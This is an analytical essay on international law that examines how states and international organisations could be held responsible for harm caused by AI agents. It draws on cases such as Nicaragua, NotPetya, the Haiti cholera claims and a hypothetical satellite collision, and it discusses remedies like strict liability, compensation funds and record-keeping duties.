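Under the 2001 articles, a state answers for its organs, such as ministries and armed forces (Article 4), even when they disobey orders (Article 7). It also answers for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8) and for conduct it adopts as its own (Article 11), but none of these rules mentions software.

Part IV of *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the rules should cover AI agents anyway, without making them legal persons. An agent depends completely on the state that supplies its instructions and computing power, as a state organ does. The state can also halt it at any moment, which is a form of control. International legal personality would be counterproductive, because harm could then be attributed to the agent instead of the state. A new treaty on liability for AI would be clearer but slow to negotiate.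 States could settle the question of attribution sooner by writing a rule for it into each treaty that their agents follow.

The main objection is that the commission's own commentary requires "some action or omission" by people, alone or in a group, before anything counts as a state's act. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that "some" is a low bar, since people configure, deploy and instruct the agents. Other lawyers think only a change in the law could make an AI system's conduct count as a state's.

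The argument from control is also shaky. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that financing, organising and equipping a rebel force, and even selecting its targets, did not amount to effective control. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that a state can switch off an AI agent, which it cannot do to a militia. But a state whose agent did the damage in two seconds could argue that being able to switch it off gave the state no real control.

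Article 4 offers a simpler way to hold a state responsible. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that a military cyber command is an organ of the state. If the command deploys an AI system, the state is therefore responsible, and nobody has to prove control over each action. In the hospital case, the officer who gave the agent its task worked for A, so B can rely on the officer's conduct without having to settle the agent's legal status.

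### Two views of military AI

*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) relies on the same link and concludes that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. In its example, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee a militia at night and approach an army base, where the defence system mistakes them for attackers.

In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check the threat, and they wrongly confirm it. The commander then orders the system to fire. The state has arguably broken no rule, because the ban on attacking civilians seems to allow for honest and reasonable mistakes. In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without anyone checking. Here the state is responsible, because the commander, who is part of a state organ, was wrong to use a weapon that fires without this check.

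The villagers' claim is therefore weaker in the version with more human involvement. The result would be the same if the sentries had also made the first mistake, so AI isn't the reason. Pacholska thinks the second version is unfair in one way, because a commander could be punished for a fault in a weapon that had passed every review. Pacholska suggests changing the law to treat fully autonomous weapons as "agents" of the state, so that the state would answer for them directly.

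In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin agrees that states remain responsible but finds attribution harder. On this view, a human action or omission must have helped cause the breach. The conduct of an operator who has a few seconds to veto a target, and no independent way to assess it, may not meet this requirement. The relevant conduct is then that of the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

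A state can be responsible before anyone is hurt. It may breach its duty to ensure respect for the laws of war if it buys a targeting system without checking that the system can comply with them, and the supplier's secrecy does not excuse the failure to check.

The two disagree about causation, which Pacholska says the law of state responsibility does not require. The difference matters little when one army buys, deploys and operates a system, but it could matter a great deal when a ministry buys a system and lends it to another state. Boutin's approach gives an injured state more places to look for evidence, because test reports and purchase contracts are easier to examine than what an operator did in four minutes at a screen. But it depends on a duty to test. The laws of war and human rights law contain such duties, while peacetime rules on satellites and computer networks are much less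 developed.

Whether a mistake excuses a state also depends on how the rule is worded. An honest error by an AI agent would be much harder to excuse under a rule that "no party shall disrupt the operation of a hospital" than under a promise to "take reasonable care."

### Proving whose agent it was

B may never get as far as these arguments if it cannot show where the attack came from. Malik and colleagues propose separating the evidence into three levels:

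- Technical attribution shows which state's system acted, using traces such as reused code.
- Operational attribution shows which unit or commander configured and activated it.
- Command attribution shows that the commander knew, or should have known, what kinds of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps against unlawful ones.

They apply this to NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. A 2020 American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers supplied the technical evidence. No public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine, so the other two levels remain unproven. The evidence on Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, has the same gaps. Both programs followed fixed instructions, so they show how hard it is to get evidence but little about learned AI.

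Separating the levels is useful because the third mainly concerns the criminal liability of individuals. B can claim against A without proving what A's commander knew, as long as it can show that one of A's organs ran the system.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by several of the same researchers, proposes a treaty clause under which a state would be responsible for what an autonomous cyber weapon does within its authorised limits, even if no person chose the target. The state would not be responsible if it could show that the system had scored above a threshold for human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This exception would hold states to a lower standard than Article 7, which makes a state responsible for a soldier who exceeds orders. It is hard to see why a state should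 answer for less when it uses a machine.

### When an international organisation uses AI

The 2011 articles apply the same two steps to international organisations. Klabbers (2022), in *Responsibility as Opportunism*, calls this a "facile analogy with States". States have signed thousands of treaties, while organisations are parties to few, so it is often unclear which obligation an organisation could have breached. Attribution is also difficult because organisations do little without their members. If NATO authorises force and Belgian troops kill someone, the death depended on both NATO's decision and Belgium's, and neither controls the other the way a state controls its army.

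AI could divide such decisions further. OECD's *NATO Plans AI-Assisted Drone Network to Bolster Eastern Flank Defense* (2026) describes a planned network of drones and sensors in which people would still make the targeting decisions. If the network misidentified a bus as a military vehicle and a Belgian officer ordered a strike on it, NATO could blame the officer, while Belgium could blame the network.

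Pacholska addresses this problem in *Many Hands in the Black Box*, a book chapter on AI surveillance by NATO and Frontex, the EU's border agency. According to a summary by the Asser Institute (2023), Pacholska would count an organisation's own equipment as one of its "agents". The organisation would then be responsible for its AI system's part in a wrongful act and could not outsource its responsibilities to the machine. Pacholska considers surveillance drones more likely to lead to privacy violations than to unlawful attacks in the near future.

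Ownership is a clear test, but it doesn't cover equipment that an organisation uses and doesn't own. DCAF's *Militarized surveillance* (2026) reports that an Airbus subsidiary helps operate surveillance drones for Frontex. Human Rights Watch says that private aerial surveillance for the agency has enabled the Libyan coast guard to find migrant boats and return people to detention and abuse. Frontex says that the flights serve search and rescue. To cover contractors, a claimant could use the International Court of Justice's older and broader definition of an organisation's agent as "any person through whom it acts". That definition covers the company, but it is unclear whether it also covers the company's software.

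Another difficulty is that organisations often harm people through lawful choices. When the World Health Organization declares a pandemic, much of the world economy suffers, but almost any decision it made would harm someone. Klabbers accepts that the articles can deal with obvious wrongs, such as an official punishing refugees in a camp, but thinks these are rare. An AI system that ranks villages for food aid would mostly cause lawful harm.

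### The barrier of immunity

People harmed by an organisation can rarely use the 2011 articles, because the articles are written for claims by states or other organisations. They can turn to a national court instead, but the organisation can usually plead immunity, which is meant to prevent any one country from controlling an organisation through that country's courts. *Accountability of international organisations for human rights violations* (2013), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), describes this immunity as generally absolute unless the organisation waives it.

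The Haiti cholera claims show what this means for victims. In October 2010 cholera broke out downstream from a camp of UN peacekeepers, and nearly 10,000 people died. Lawyers for 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation in 2011. The UN replied in 2013 that the claims were "not receivable". American courts then dismissed a lawsuit, citing a 1946 convention that gives the UN immunity. The same convention requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims, but an appeals court held in 2016 that the UN kept its immunity even if it had not provided one. The UN apologised that December and announced a $400 million plan for Haiti, but donors supplied only a small part of the money.

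The victims might have lost even without immunity. In *The (Possible) Responsibility of IOM under International Law* (2023), Klabbers writes that the UN seems to have followed health procedures that had worked for half a century. The UN could at worst be accused of negligence, and it is unclear which rule of international law obliges it to take care. An organisation whose AI system caused a disaster after passing all the usual tests could use the same defence.

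In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity of international organisations in American courts. Fishermen and farmers from Gujarat in India had sued the World Bank's private lending arm over pollution from a coal-fired power station it had helped finance. The Court ruled that international organisations generally have the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over some commercial activities. But lower courts later dismissed the case because the conduct at its centre had taken place in India. The ruling would not have helped the Haitians either, because the UN's own convention gives it wider immunity.

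The World Food Programme, a UN body with legal immunity, already uses automated decisions. *International Organizations and AI-Supported Humanitarian Aid* (Veber, 2024) describes a payment system in Jordan that let 76,000 Syrian refugees buy food with an eye scan. The programme has also hired the data company Palantir. EU rules on data and AI may formally apply to such work, but Veber argues that immunity generally prevents anyone from enforcing them against the programme. Its internal rules therefore matter most, and they rely heavily on consent, which is hardly free when the alternative is going without food. A refugee whom the scanner wrongly rejected would have to complain to the programme itself.

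### A collision in orbit

An international organisation runs a screening service for satellites, like the one Starling tested. During a solar storm, its forecasting model miscalculates the drag on a satellite that a company in State A operates, and sends the satellite a command to climb. The satellite executes the command within minutes, without anyone at the company being involved. It hits a $100 million satellite owned by a company in State B. Debris later destroys a $50 million satellite from State C, and one fragment falls through a warehouse roof in State D, causing $2 million of damage.

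Attribution is easier in space than in cyber defence. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage that its space objects do to other states or their people. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the territory or launch site, so one satellite can have several launching states. For simplicity, A and B are the only ones here.

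Under the 1972 Liability Convention, liability for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight is absolute, so D does not have to prove that anyone made a mistake. It can claim the full $2 million from either A or B.

Under Article III, however, A pays B for damage in orbit only if the damage was due to A's fault or the fault of people for whom A is responsible. The convention doesn't define fault, and *Space AI* (2025) notes that international law does not explain how to judge it when an error in a model causes the accident. An AI system is not one of the "persons" in Article III, so its error alone does not make A liable. B has to identify a person who fell short of a reasonable standard.

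B could argue that A's company or A's regulator was at fault. Careful operators screen a new path, but the company let its satellite follow the service's instructions without doing so. The regulator may have licensed the satellite without asking how it would behave in a solar storm. If B can prove either, the fault lies in a bad decision that people made months earlier, much as Boutin suggests for weapons. But if the company had tested its software, screened the path and had no reason to doubt the service, there would be no fault, and B would recover nothing from A even though A's satellite changed course.

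C also has to prove that either A or B was at fault, and can then collect full compensation from one of them. If B's company had failed to share its satellite's path, a tribunal might assign 70% of the fault to A and 30% to B. C could claim the full $50 million from A, which could then recover $15 million from B.

The organisation's model gave the advice that led to the harm, but the organisation is the hardest party to hold responsible. It can accept the Liability Convention, but the convention covers damage caused by space objects, and a computer on the ground isn't one. Under the 2011 articles, the advice is clearly the organisation's own act, but giving wrong advice breaks no obvious obligation to B. The Outer Space Treaty makes an organisation and its member states share responsibility for the organisation's activities in space. B could argue that steering satellites is such an activity,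 but the drafters were probably thinking of organisations that fly satellites themselves.

| Who claims | From whom | What they must prove | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State D | A or B | The fragment came from the collision | Identifying the fragment |
| State B | A | Fault by A or people it answers for | A's company took proper care |
| State C | A or B | Fault by either, and the source of the debris | Nobody was at fault |
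| B's company | A's company, in a national court | Usually negligence | No court with jurisdiction, or no negligence |
| State A or B | The organisation | Breach of an obligation owed to that state | No clear obligation |
| Either company | The organisation, in a national court | A broken contract or negligence | Immunity |

B's company cannot bring a claim under the convention. Its government has to do so, normally within a year, and may decide not to in order to protect its relations with A. If the two states cannot agree, either can ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both have accepted that beforehand.

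Nobody knows how a commission would apply the fault rule. *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) counts only one claim under the convention by that date, which Canada made after the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 came down in Canada. Canada claimed C$6 million and settled for half. When an American satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009, neither government made a claim. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026) calls the fault rule "nearly inoperative" because tracking data are too poor to prove what each object and operator did before a collision.

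### Remedies

Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes a proposal by the legal scholar David Vladeck to infer liability from the harm itself when nobody can establish fault, in effect insurance run by the courts. Strict liability suits the warehouse owner, who did nothing to cause the damage. It is less helpful between A and B, because both satellites were part of the collision and each state would be strictly liable to the other. They would still need a rule for dividing the loss, such as making the state whose satellite changed course last pay. France makes its space operators strictly liable for harm on the ground, with the state covering claims above a limit, but keeps the fault rule for harm in orbit.

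A compensation fund could pay B and C without anyone having to decide who was to blame. There are about 16,000 working satellites, so a yearly levy of $10,000 on each would raise $160 million, just enough to cover the $150 million that B and C lost. Oil companies already finance a similar international fund for tanker spills. A flat levy would charge careful and careless operators the same, so the fund could offer discounts to operators that share data on their satellites' paths and reclaim money from any that turned out to be negligent. SpaceX would pay most of the levy and presumably want a say in the rules.

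Neither remedy works against the organisation unless it waives some of its immunity. PACE called for clear guidelines on waivers. An organisation that decides after an accident whether to waive its immunity is judging its own case, so the screening service should agree to arbitration in advance, up to a sum it can insure. PACE also wanted member states to be held responsible when an organisation cannot be, but by default they rarely are. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in the 1980s, British courts refused to make its members pay its debts because the council was a separate legal person. The Liability Convention, however, lets a claimant turn to the member states if an organisation hasn't paid within six months for damage caused by its own satellites. States could extend that rule to damage caused by an organisation's advice.

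Duties to keep records are the easiest remedy to adopt, because regulators can write them into licences without a new treaty. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, for every act of an AI agent, a court should be able to establish whom the agent was acting for, whether it had authority, and what rights and obligations followed. For the collision, the record would need to include the service's message, the model version, the data the model used and any checks that A's satellite made. An outside body should hold a copy, and a tribunal could presume fault if an operator's records were missing. These measures would make the fault rule much easier to apply between A and B. They would not help either of them against the organisation, which would keep its immunity even if the record of the model's error were complete.
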